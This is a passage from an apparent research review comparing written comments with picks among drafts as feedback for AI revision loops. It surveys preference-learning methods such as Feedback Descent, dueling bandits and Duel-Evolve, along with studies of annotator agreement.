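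Jeon and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this. The robot had to estimate the value of each of three colours in a grid, and it could ask ten questions. It chose the kind of question expected to rule out the most possible rewards. Averaged over 50 true rewards, demonstrations were better at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Combining the two produced a more accurate reward than demonstrations alone and reached it in fewer questions than comparisons alone.

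The experiment used error-free simulated answers instead of real people, so it probably overstates how well both kinds of feedback work. The order still makes sense for writing, where a user might first describe what they want and then pick among drafts. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh similarly combined a written description with one ranking in their work on walking robots.

Jeon and colleagues also note that when people can choose between kinds of feedback, the choice itself is informative. If a user who normally just picks suddenly writes a comment, the drafts probably have a problem that picks can't fix.

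### Measurements from recommender systems

Most measurements comparing text with choices come from systems that recommend films, songs or products. The usual method, collaborative filtering, predicts that people with similar histories of ratings or clicks will like similar things.

*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways of representing the same users' preferences: their interactions with items, a free-form text profile, and a table of features that a language model extracted from the profile. Predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering when users had little history, and remained competitive as histories grew. The table retained most of the useful information in the text, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a limited number of nameable features, as in the eight-feature example.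 Combining all three representations worked best, so the interactions must have contained some information that the text lacked.

These results favour text, but they don't show how many picks carry as much information as one comment. Clicking differs from choosing among a fixed set of drafts, and a recommender selects existing items, whereas a revising model has to write a new one.

People also seem to know things about their taste that their past choices don't reveal. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predicted their own film ratings better than MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and several recommenders that the researchers built. These ranged from one that used only a film's average rating to one that described every user and film by 64 hidden factors, and the training data included a public collection of 32 million ratings. But people can guess that they will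 enjoy a film without being able to explain why, so the result doesn't show that they could put this knowledge in a comment.

Text looks less useful in other studies. In *Textual User Taste* (2026), which predicts what music people will play next, listening behaviour was the strongest single source of information, although adding a text profile improved the predictions. The profiles did contain personal information, because a language model's ranking score rose from 0.656 to 0.776 when it received a listener's own profile and fell to 0.477 when it received another listener's. A score of 1 means that the right answer always comes first. However, a model generated these profiles, so they are weak evidence of what listeners would have written themselves.

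Product reviews are closer to critiques, because people write them about one item. *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (2026) added the text of reviews to a standard recommender. This made its predictions of numerical ratings more accurate but didn't necessarily improve its ranking of the items. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that people's ratings don't always match what they write. A model could likewise receive a pick and a comment that don't match, for example if a user marks the photocopier speech as best and then writes that it should be more serious.

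## When does a written comment do better than a pick?

A comment can state what a model would have to infer from a pick, for example that a speech should be more serious. This should produce better drafts, or good drafts in fewer rounds. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. People commented on a model's faulty programs, noting for example that the code added up every element of a list instead of every other one. A second model rewrote the programs, and the first model trained on the rewrites that passed their tests. It then solved 36% of simple Python problems on the first attempt, compared with 26% without this training and 22% after training on the reference solutions.

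That experiment compared comments with finished solutions, not with picks. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) presents the strongest case against picks without reasons.

### Feedback Descent

The method is a self-refinement loop with one new candidate per round:

1. The model receives the best candidate so far and the reasons from all earlier comparisons, and writes a new candidate.
2. An evaluator compares the two and returns a preference, with a written reason that explains why the winner is better and how to improve.
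3. If the evaluator prefers the new candidate, it becomes the best so far. The reason joins the list either way, so the model can also learn from a failed attempt.

A preference shows only whether the last change was an improvement, while a written reason also shows what to change next. In a trial with drawings of unicorns, one reason was "make sure the legs are connected to the body". Lee and colleagues compare the difference to knowing your height on a hillside versus knowing which way is uphill.

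They support the comparison with a proof. Suppose each draft is a point *z* in a space with *d* dimensions, *r*(*z*) is its quality and *z*\* is the best possible draft. After *T* revisions guided by reasons, the expected shortfall is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\mu\alpha^2}{L(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)}\right)^{T}\big[r(z^\star)-r(z_0)\big]$$

Here α measures how strongly the reasons point uphill on average, σ measures how noisy they are, and μ and *L* describe the shape of the hill. The shortfall shrinks by a constant factor each round, and *d* doesn't appear in the formula. With best-of-*N* sampling, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to *N*^(−2/*d*), so halving it takes 2^(*d*/2) times as many drafts, or about a thousand times as many when *d* is 20.

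The proof assumes that quality varies smoothly, that it has no local peaks below the highest one, and that the reasons become more precise as the draft approaches perfection. Lee and colleagues say the proof is motivation, not a guarantee for real text. Each reason must also cover every dimension at once. If each covers only one, as a user's comment often would, the number of rounds grows in proportion to *d*.

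Best-of-N sampling is also a weak baseline, because it never builds on its best draft. Simple hill climbing tries a small random change and keeps it if the chooser prefers the result. On a smooth hill like this one, with sensible step sizes, the number of tries it needs also grows roughly in proportion to *d*. So under this theory, a comment about one feature has no exponential advantage over a pick in a loop that revises the chosen draft.

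Another theoretical result has a similar limit. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider a learner who must find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with *S* options for each step. The last column shows roughly how many attempts this takes with five steps and ten options, ignoring constant factors:

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Example |
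|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S* to the power *L* | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | *L* | 5 |
| The full solution | A constant | 1 |

The first row covers all-or-nothing feedback, but a pick can also reward partial progress. Suppose the chooser prefers the attempt with the longest correct opening. The learner can then show ten attempts that differ only in the first step, keep the winner and move on to the second step. This finds the solution in five rounds and 50 attempts, the same total as when the learner is told where each mistake is. A comment that says how to fix the mistake still needs only a tenth as many attempts, if the comment is right and the learner understands it.

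### What happens without the reasons

Lee and colleagues tested the method on images, prompts and molecules. For the images, a language model wrote code that drew four subjects in five styles, and GPT-5-mini compared the drawings and gave reasons. After five rounds, the drawings won every comparison with drawings made by direct prompting in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style. When the loop started from drawings made with the judge's criteria in the prompt, its drawings still won every comparison in 13 of the 20 combinations and at least half in the rest.

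The second test used Feedback Descent to improve the prompts for four tasks, including fact-checking and answering questions that require several documents. Across two models, it beat GEPA, a specialised method that also uses written reflection, in four of eight comparisons and lost the other four. On the smaller model, it also beat GRPO, which trains the model on numerical scores, by 3 to 21 points on all four tasks.

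Only the molecule experiment included a run with the reasons removed. The model proposed drug-like molecules for six proteins, and software estimated how tightly each would bind, with a penalty for molecules unlike real drugs. These are the average scores:

| Feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| Preferences and reasons | 9.91 |
| Preferences only | 8.17 |
| None (independent sampling) | 8.13 |
| Reasons shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

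When preferences came with reasons, the method slightly surpassed the average score (9.89) of the best molecules for each protein in a database of 260,155 molecules. Preferences without reasons were almost no help, beating independent sampling on three proteins and losing to it on the other three.

This is the best evidence for comments, but the gap depends heavily on one protein, where reasons raised the score from 5.86 to 10.62. Without it, the average advantage of reasons falls from 1.74 to 1.14. The differences among the lower three rows deserve little weight. In the full results, two of these runs have exactly the same mean and standard deviation for two different proteins, which may be a copying error.

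More importantly, the reasons came from measurement software rather than from someone explaining a preference, and they contained facts that the model could not get from the molecules' formulas, including details of the simulated binding and comparisons with known drugs. A model comparing two speeches has less need of such help because it can read both. The preferences-only run also lacked a step like TPO's, in which the model writes its own explanation. So the experiment shows that reasons are valuable when they add information that the candidates don't contain, as when a user knows that the retiring colleague hates jokes about age.

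### Experts' comments against experts' votes

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, tested comments and picks with real people and long texts. They asked 411 finance professionals to compare three chatbots' answers to 520 questions about companies. About seven to ten experts reviewed the answers to each question. They chose the best answer, then wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. They did not mark a worst answer.

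A language model then wrote two revisions of each winning answer, one using a summary of the experts' comments and the other using only their votes and the text of all three answers. For the 50 questions on which the experts agreed most, 100 other professionals rated the original winner and both revisions without knowing which was which.

| | Original winner | Revised from comments | Revised from votes |
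|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Questions on which it rated highest | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| "No further improvement needed", among those who preferred it | 42% | 52% | 41% |

Both revisions beat the original, but the 0.04 difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The difference in the last row isn't statistically significant either. Comments led to more summaries and tables, while votes more often led to extra content that the experts hadn't asked for. But the vote-based revisions were better at removing irrelevant material. In one case, the model cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478.

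The tie may reflect the revision prompts rather than the value of picks. When the model used votes to revise the winning answer, its instructions were to keep whatever had made the answer win and to add industry standards and outside knowledge. The instructions to compare answers applied only to the two losers, which the second group of experts never saw. The vote-based revision was therefore close to ordinary self-critique of a good draft. The study also had no version revised without feedback, so we can't tell how much either votes or comments contributed.

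The suggestions for improvement were also short. They averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or had no more than five. The experts were probably skimming the answers. In the pilot, the three answers to a question totaled about 1,480 words, and most people spent two to three minutes on each question. Reading everything in that time would take 490 to 740 words a minute, with no time left for writing.

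Comments could help more than votes when experts wrote something specific. For a question about T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years, all nine experts chose the same answer, and they suggested putting the latest year first and adding a chart. Ten new experts rated the original 5.7, the vote-based revision 7.8 and the comment-based revision 8.3.

Revision mainly helped weak answers. The weakest gained up to four points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Some of this would happen by chance, since any alternative to an answer with an unusually high rating tends to be rated lower. But Ling and colleagues also found that revisions of strong answers restructured them unnecessarily, so a user who likes a draft may do better to stop there.

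### Marking good and bad passages

CH-Wang and colleagues used a more precise kind of comment to train a model. Four people marked passages they liked or disliked in long answers and gave reasons, mostly by ticking boxes from a list of 39. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and 0.5 liked ones. The model that had written the answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fixed the disliked passages one at a time. Preference tuning used each revision as the chosen example and the version before it as the rejected one.

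People then compared the tuned models' answers on 40 new prompts. On a chess-style rating scale, the model tuned on ordinary pairwise comparisons scored 1465, and the one tuned on passage-by-passage edits scored 1634. A gap of that size means the edit-tuned model would win about 73% of comparisons between the two, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true gap could be close to zero. Tuning on only the first edit from each answer gave 1525, and tuning on the first and last versions gave 1612.

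These pairs may work well because they differ in little besides the fault, unlike two independent drafts. But CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test edits the model made without human marks, so some of the improvement may come from the model's own revising. They also tested only one small model, and they changed its weights instead of its prompt.

### Can the model carry out a comment?

A correct comment is useful only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on tasks with rules a program could check, such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, the program correctly listed every rule the draft still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions to satisfy them all.

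| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

The differences came partly from how well the models revised, not only from better first drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and another small model revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 points higher. Some models hardly responded to the feedback. For example, one version of Qwen3 typically left the length unchanged whether it had to cut 10 words or add 20.

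Between 79% and 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word, depending on the kind of rule. For two models, deleting the earlier conversation raised the share of runs that produced a new draft at the next step by 42 and 49 percentage points, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points.

A weak model can fail to follow a detailed comment, but the best models in the test carried out exact instructions almost perfectly, which makes comments more attractive than they were a few years ago. A request like "make it warmer" is harder because no program can list what is still wrong. With a weak model, a pick has the advantage of letting the user reject a failed revision and keep the earlier draft.

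### What a comment costs

Typing is slower than clicking, but reading usually takes longer than either. In the study of marked passages, the extra marks and reasons added only 9% to the time people needed for a pairwise comparison.

A comment can be quicker than a pick because it requires only one candidate. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people teach a robot arm either by choosing between two movements or by watching one and commenting on it, for example that the arm should stay farther from the stove. Comments were 11.3% more time-efficient, and people rated the results 23.9% higher. Like Jeon and colleagues' model, the method also learns from what people choose to mention.

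By a rough calculation, commenting on one draft is quicker than picking the best and worst of five once each draft is longer than about 30 words. This assumes that a short comment takes half a minute to think of and type, and that the user reads 240 words a minute. Picking means reading four extra drafts, which takes half a minute if each is 30 words long. Picking is much quicker for slogans, but for a two-minute speech of about 280 words, the extra reading takes more than four and a half minutes. The comparison would shift towards picking if users skimmed, or if the comment took several minutes to work out.

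People must be willing to write comments, as well as have the time. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". The paper's interviews with 16 regular users suggest that people struggle to establish common ground with the model, check its answers, express what is wrong and give enough detail. In a second study, 20 people gave more frequent and better feedback when the interface helped them with these problems.

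When feedback is optional, clicks are no more popular than comments. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for programmers gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool for reviewing papers voted on 2.5% of the comments they saw. These rates don't carry over directly to a revision loop, where users get something in return for their feedback. But they are not evidence that people avoid comments merely because clicking is easier.

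### What people leave out of comments

People can write a comment only about something they have noticed and can name. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared several sources of feedback on websites built by language models. Written feedback from people produced the fewest criticisms and generally the smallest revisions. Criticisms inferred from watching people use the sites led to much larger revisions. One model added 365 lines of code in response to them, compared with 188 for written feedback. Search was the most common topic in the inferred criticisms (26%), while written feedback concentrated on filters and sorting (25%) and the shopping cart and checkout (20%). People evidently ran into problems that they didn't write down, although more code doesn't mean a better website.

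*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that the critiques people preferred did not always lead to the revisions they preferred. So users who write a thoughtful comment may still want to see several revisions and pick one.

Picks have the clearest advantage when a quality is easy to see but hard to describe. When people in Clark, Hejna and Sadigh's trial wanted a robot to walk playfully or nervously, one ranking of four gaits improved the result much more than written comments did. The humanoid jump was similar, since the volunteer could recognise a promising attempt but would have struggled to describe how every joint should move. Comments did better than picks in Yang and colleagues' trial, probably in part because they concerned things with obvious names, such as speed, height or distance from the stove.

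### Choosing between picks and comments

A written comment does better than a pick when the user can name the problem and the output is longer than a few lines, especially if the comment contains a fact or wish that the model couldn't infer from the drafts. If the user can't name the problem, forcing an explanation may do harm. In the molecule experiment, reasons that belonged to other molecules led to a lower average score than no feedback. Those reasons were random, so they were worse than a user's honest guess, but the model had no way to detect that they were irrelevant.

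Users don't always have to write the comment themselves. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, tested a feedback form with 13 eBay users. Most liked having a short list of reasons to click, and several thought their feedback was more likely to be useful if they could also add details in their own words. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) reports that when people described objects in pictures, letting them select a suggested sentence instead of typing one cut the estimated effort by 56.7%, and measured times closely matched the estimate. A revision loop could offer a similar list after each pick, much as Wojtowicz and colleagues let people keep or delete inferred reasons, but the user's real reason might not be on the list.

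Comments and picks can also do different jobs in the same loop. Chen and colleagues trained a model on summaries revised in line with people's comments, then used a reward model trained on comparisons to choose the best of several new summaries. The chosen summaries were better than those produced with comments alone, and about as good as human-written ones. For the retirement speech, the user might first write that the colleague hates fuss and once broke the photocopier, then pick among drafts once they differ only in tone.

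## Which candidates should be shown, and how many picks are needed?

Once a user has settled on the photocopier speech, the model has to decide what to show next. It could write five close variations on the favourite, which would probably all be decent, but a pick among them would reveal little more than which opening line the user prefers. It could also include a speech in verse. The user will most likely reject it, but if they don't, the model has learned something about their taste that close variations would not have revealed.

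*Exploitation* means showing the candidates most likely to be good, and *exploration* means showing uncertain ones to learn about them. A person can read only so many drafts, so showing more candidates of one kind leaves room for fewer of the other.

### Dueling bandits

Mathematicians model this trade-off as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and loses money testing poor ones. In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner shows a person two options and observes only which one they prefer, rather than a payout.

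Most of this work assumes the *Bradley-Terry formula*, which is the reward-model formula in another form. Each candidate has a positive strength *s*, equal to *e* raised to the power of its score, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Suppose a user compares drafts A and B four times and prefers A three times, then compares B and C three times and prefers B twice. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 6/(6+2) = 3/4 and 2/(2+1) = 2/3. They also predict that A would beat C 6/7 of the time, even though the user never compared them. Predicting such results can save many comparisons, because 20 candidates form 190 pairs. The formula also applies to larger sets, so a user shown all three drafts would pick A with probability 6/9.

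The choice of candidates to show is usually measured by *regret*, the gap in quality between the best candidate and the ones shown. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to calculate it, using either the average of the two candidates shown or only the better one. Using the better one suits a user revising a speech, because a bad draft shown next to a good one only adds reading time.

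### Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, applied dueling bandits to the search for a good prompt. Their method is for a user who can tell which of two responses is better but can't score a prompt with a number. It works like this:

1. The user supplies a few examples of the task or a rough first prompt, and ChatGPT turns these into a pool of prompts.
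2. A small neural network estimates the quality of every prompt from the picks so far.
3. The system selects two prompts, the target model answers both, and the user picks the better response.
4. The system adds the pick to its record, retrains the network on the whole record and returns to step 3.

When the picks run out, the system returns the prompt with the highest estimate among those it has tried.

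The selection in step 3 combines exploitation and exploration. One of the two prompts is the current favourite, and the other is a challenger:

$$x_{\text{fav}} = \arg\max_x h(x), \qquad x_{\text{chal}} = \arg\max_x \big[h(x) + \nu\, u(x, x_{\text{fav}})\big]$$

Here *h* is the network's estimate of a prompt's quality, and *u* is its uncertainty about how the prompt compares with the favourite. The uncertainty is large for prompts unlike the favourite and unlike those in earlier comparisons. The constant ν controls how much the system explores. Suppose ν is 1 and the favourite has an estimate of 2.0. A prompt with an estimate of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 1.7. Another with an estimate of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 1.2 scores 2.2. The system therefore shows the second prompt, although it is probably worse than the first.

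Lin and colleagues ran the method for 150 picks on 30 simple language tasks, with 200 prompts for each, and on prompts for four images. They also used it to choose among 50 ready-made responses to each of ten questions. On average, it found better candidates than random search and two other bandit methods. These are some of the paper's own illustrations, with the share of 20 test examples that the best prompt so far got right:

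| Task | At the start | Partway | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of a word | 45% | 45% (5 picks) | 70% (10 picks) |
| Sort words alphabetically | 40% | 75% (30 picks) | 85% (60 picks) |
| Name the larger animal | 30% | 55% (60 picks) | 100% (120 picks) |
| Label a text positive or negative | 0% | 0% (60 picks) | 90% (120 picks) |

A simulated chooser, not a person, made all of these picks by comparing the prompts' test accuracy, the images' similarity to a target image, or the scores from a reward model. The researchers rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 10 to keep the picks from being too noisy. If the scores follow a bell curve, the simulated chooser would have more than a 10% chance of error on only about one random pair in eight. People are much less reliable, and when Lin and colleagues made the picks very noisy, all the methods performed about equally.

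With the simulated chooser, results got worse when the system showed random pairs or never explored (ν = 0). Exploring ten times as much did little harm, because one of the two prompts shown was always the favourite.

### Prompt Duel Optimizer

A person might make 150 picks for a prompt that a company will use every day, but is unlikely to make that many for one speech. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an LLM judge, which can make hundreds of picks.

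The PDO system chooses which prompts to compare by *Double Thompson Sampling*. For each prompt, it randomly draws plausible chances of beating the others, given the results so far, and selects a prompt that does well in this draw. A prompt that keeps losing is almost never selected, but one with few comparisons sometimes is. A second draw selects an opponent from the prompts that haven't clearly lost to the first. The final winner is the prompt that beats the largest number of opponents more than half the time.

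Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, starting with 20 prompts and running 30 rounds of 25 duels. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the answers. Among methods without access to correct answers, PDO found the best prompt on 13 tasks. On a task that involves tracking seven objects as people swap them, it reached 64.1%, against 54.3% for the next best method.

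PDO did worse on a task about geometric shapes, where its judge, Llama, was often wrong. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama identified the correct one only 59% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 87% of the time, and with it as the judge, PDO overtook its main rival.

In a test on questions from a search engine, Wu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to choose the pairs carefully. Averaging their results over four kinds of question gives these scores out of 5:

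| Rounds | Random pairs | Double Thompson Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.21 | 4.31 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 4.37 |
| 15 | 4.31 | 4.41 |

Random pairs needed 15 rounds to reach the score that well-chosen pairs reached in 5. Choosing pairs well therefore cut the number of comparisons by about two-thirds, though the difference in quality was only a tenth of a point.

### Fixed pools and new candidates

With a fixed pool, the result can't be better than the best candidate in it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the winning prompt for naming the larger animal ended with a stray list of five animals, left over from the examples. The picks could rank this prompt first but couldn't remove the list.

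PDO gets around this limit by replacing part of its pool. After rounds 10 and 20, it drops the ten worst prompts and has the model write ten variations on the leading ones. Wu and colleagues compared this with keeping the original 20 prompts throughout. Replacing prompts brought a statistically significant improvement on eight of the 16 tasks, including about six points each on geometric shapes, the seven objects and a puzzle about liars, and made no clear difference on the other eight. The average gain was just under two points, so PDO did nearly as well with a decent starting pool alone.

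New candidates made a much larger difference in *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). This method looks for the best answer to a single problem rather than a prompt for many problems, and one model writes and judges all the answers. Each generation has three steps:

1. A version of the Bradley-Terry model combines all the comparisons so far into an estimate of each answer's quality, with a margin of error.
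2. Thompson sampling selects pairs of promising answers, and the model judges each pair twice with the order swapped. The method discards any pair where the two verdicts disagree.
3. The model reads several of the better answers with their estimated scores and writes a batch of new ones.

Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, got 94% of 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems right with this method, at least 20 percentage points more than with any other method tested. Accuracy did not improve with best-of-N sampling, which used the same kind of comparisons but never generated new answers based on the winners. A larger Gemma model solved 37.4% of 99 programming problems, over 12 points more than with Feedback Descent or GEPA.

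The mathematics result is better evidence for picks than the programming result, because the programming prompts gave the model much more information, including test results and the judge's explanations of recent wins and losses. The comparison with Feedback Descent also favors Duel-Evolve, which wrote 12 new mathematics answers per generation, while Feedback Descent normally writes one. Over 150 generations, Duel-Evolve wrote 1,800 answers to each problem. No person could judge that many, but the model's own picks were evidently good enough to lead it to answers it rarely found otherwise.

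Best-and-worst selection in a revision loop is closer to Duel-Evolve than to choosing from a fixed pool, because every round produces new drafts. A fixed pool still makes sense when new candidates are hard to produce, or when someone has to approve every candidate in advance.

### How many candidates to show

A larger set is more likely to contain a very good draft, but the benefit shrinks quickly. The table assumes that draft quality follows a bell curve, that the user always recognises the best draft, and that they read 280-word speeches at 240 words a minute:

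| Drafts | Best draft, in standard deviations above average | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 minutes |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 minutes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.7 minutes |
| 20 | 1.87 | 23.3 minutes |

Going from two drafts to five improves the best one by 0.60 standard deviations and adds three and a half minutes of reading. Going from five to ten improves it by another 0.38 and adds almost six minutes. The user would usually do better to read five drafts, pick, and read five revisions than to read ten drafts at once. TPO's results also suggest this, since extra rounds made up for smaller sets.

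Showing larger sets may not speed up learning. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) studied a learner that shows *k* of *n* candidates at a time and is told only which one wins. In the hardest cases, the number of rounds it needs to find a near-best candidate grows in proportion to *n*, whatever *k* is, so showing five candidates takes about as many rounds as showing two.

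This result is compatible with the earlier calculation that a best pick carries up to 2.3 bits with five candidates and only one bit with two, because that calculation assumes the user never makes a mistake. When candidates are almost equally good, each of five wins only about a fifth of the time, so evidence about any one of them builds up slowly. According to Saha and Gopalan, this competition among candidates exactly cancels the advantage of testing more of them at once.

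If the user ranks the top *m* candidates instead of picking only the winner, the number of rounds can fall by a factor of about *m*, so naming a runner-up as well could halve the number of rounds. The theorem doesn't cover worst picks, and no comparable result shows whether naming the worst would save as much.

### How different the candidates should be

A pick between two nearly identical drafts is nearly random. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) shows that the number of comparisons needed to separate two candidates grows roughly with one over the square of the gap in quality. For example, if the user prefers the better draft 62% of the time, about 40 repeated comparisons would identify it with 95% confidence. If they prefer it only 52.5% of the time, it would take about 1,100. For a speech, those comparisons would be pointless, since either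 draft would do.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) seems to recommend the opposite. It argues that pairs with nearly equal scores are the most ambiguous and therefore informative. This can be right when the scores are a model's estimates. A model may give a funny speech and a solemn one the same score because it hasn't learned the user's taste, which the user's pick would then reveal. But a pick between drafts that score the same because their text is nearly identical provides no such information.

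Language models easily produce drafts that are too similar. On some problems in Duel-Evolve's programming test, up to half of a batch were duplicates. Karlekar and colleagues responded by raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from the 0.7 they used for mathematics to 1.2. ICPL also depended on a varied first set. But random variety makes the reason for a pick harder to guess, so it is better to vary something specific, such as whether the speech tells a story.

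The largest experiment on choosing what to show is Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). It tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on pairwise comparisons, using the reward model's uncertainty to select which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 picks, the tuned model did as well as one tuned conventionally on 200,000. A larger reward model made the picks. The gain came partly from updating the model after every 64 picks. The system also sampled its responses more randomly than usual so that comparing them would be informative.

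### What the theory assumes

Several theorems limit how many picks a learner needs. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove one of the strongest. When quality is a weighted sum of *d* features, their method needs a number of picks that grows roughly as

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε measures how far the returned candidate may fall short of the best one. If ε is 0.1, a person would prefer the best candidate to the returned one at most 60% of the time. Lowering that limit to 55% takes about four times as many picks. In this setting, the number of picks needed grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores that would be needed instead, so the two differ only by a constant factor.

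The method first has the user compare the pairs whose order is most uncertain, then eliminates candidates that are unlikely to be the best, and repeats. This makes the early rounds unpleasant for the user, who sees many poor candidates before the method starts to narrow them down.

The proof assumes that picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the person's taste and the set of candidates stay fixed, and that the learner knows in advance how similarity between candidates relates to their quality. A revision loop breaks at least the fixed-set assumption, and a user may well discover what they want while reading the drafts.

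The numbers of picks are also far too large for one document. In a test with 275 restaurants and simulated diners, Kayal and colleagues used 2,000 picks per run, or about seven per restaurant. Verma and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a selection rule like the one Lin and colleagues use in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, but only for extremely wide neural networks. Lin and colleagues' network had two layers of 32 units.

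None of these theorems assumes the learner has the prior knowledge that probably let TPO and ICPL work with about a dozen picks or fewer. The theory still helps predict how the number of picks grows, and it gives a good reason not to pursue small improvements.

### When to stop

Most of the improvement tends to come early. Duel-Evolve's score in mathematics rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations, reached 94% by generation 64 and stayed there until generation 150. PDO's average score rose by 0.07 between rounds 5 and 10, then by 0.04 over the next five rounds. TPO also made most of its gains early.

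However, more picks can still turn up a good candidate after a period without progress. In Lin and colleagues' test, the system's best prompt for labelling texts as positive or negative still scored zero after 60 picks but reached 90% by pick 120. A good prompt was in the pool all along, but the system hadn't identified it.

With a fixed pool of candidates, a system can calculate when to stop. It drops every candidate whose most optimistic estimate is below the leader's most pessimistic one and stops when only the leader remains. Duel-Evolve uses the same rule to discard weak answers but can't use it to decide when to stop, because the next batch may always contain something better.

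If the loop shows the old favourite alongside five new drafts each round, two wins in a row for the favourite are a simpler sign that the revisions have stopped helping. If the new drafts were typically as good as the favourite, it would win one round only about one time in six, and both rounds about one time in 11. After two wins, the user can accept the favourite or ask for something quite different, such as the speech in verse.

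## How consistent are the picks?

Two wins in a row by the same draft justify stopping only if the user would pick it again later. Consistency can mean that different people agree on the best draft, that one person makes the same pick again later, that a person's picks are *transitive* (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), or that people stand by a pick when asked about it. Researchers have measured all four, mostly with pairs of chatbot answers.

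### Do people agree with each other?

The best-known agreement figure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The people who compared answers for training agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. People choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability and recommends correcting for chance. For a two-way choice, the correction turns 73% into (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

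Recent agreement figures are often lower, partly because ties count as a separate verdict. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers and found that two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of them. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people chose among four possible verdicts. All three agreed on 39% of comparisons and all three differed on 8%, so pairs agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% by chance. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners in just 10% of cases, and most disagreements involved a tie.

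People agreed least about stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), pairs of people agreed barely more often than they would by chance. One person favoured models that reason before they write in 70% to 80% of comparisons on most criteria, while another preferred models that don't. The paper's analysis suggests people noticed the same qualities but weighted them differently, for example valuing clarity over emotional immediacy.

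### Error or taste

The best evidence on why people disagree comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined two large sets of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, and one pair can have several causes:

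| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

For instance, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Neither choice is an error. The last row comes closest to ordinary error, because people may overlook a mistake. But they may also notice it and disagree about how much it matters.

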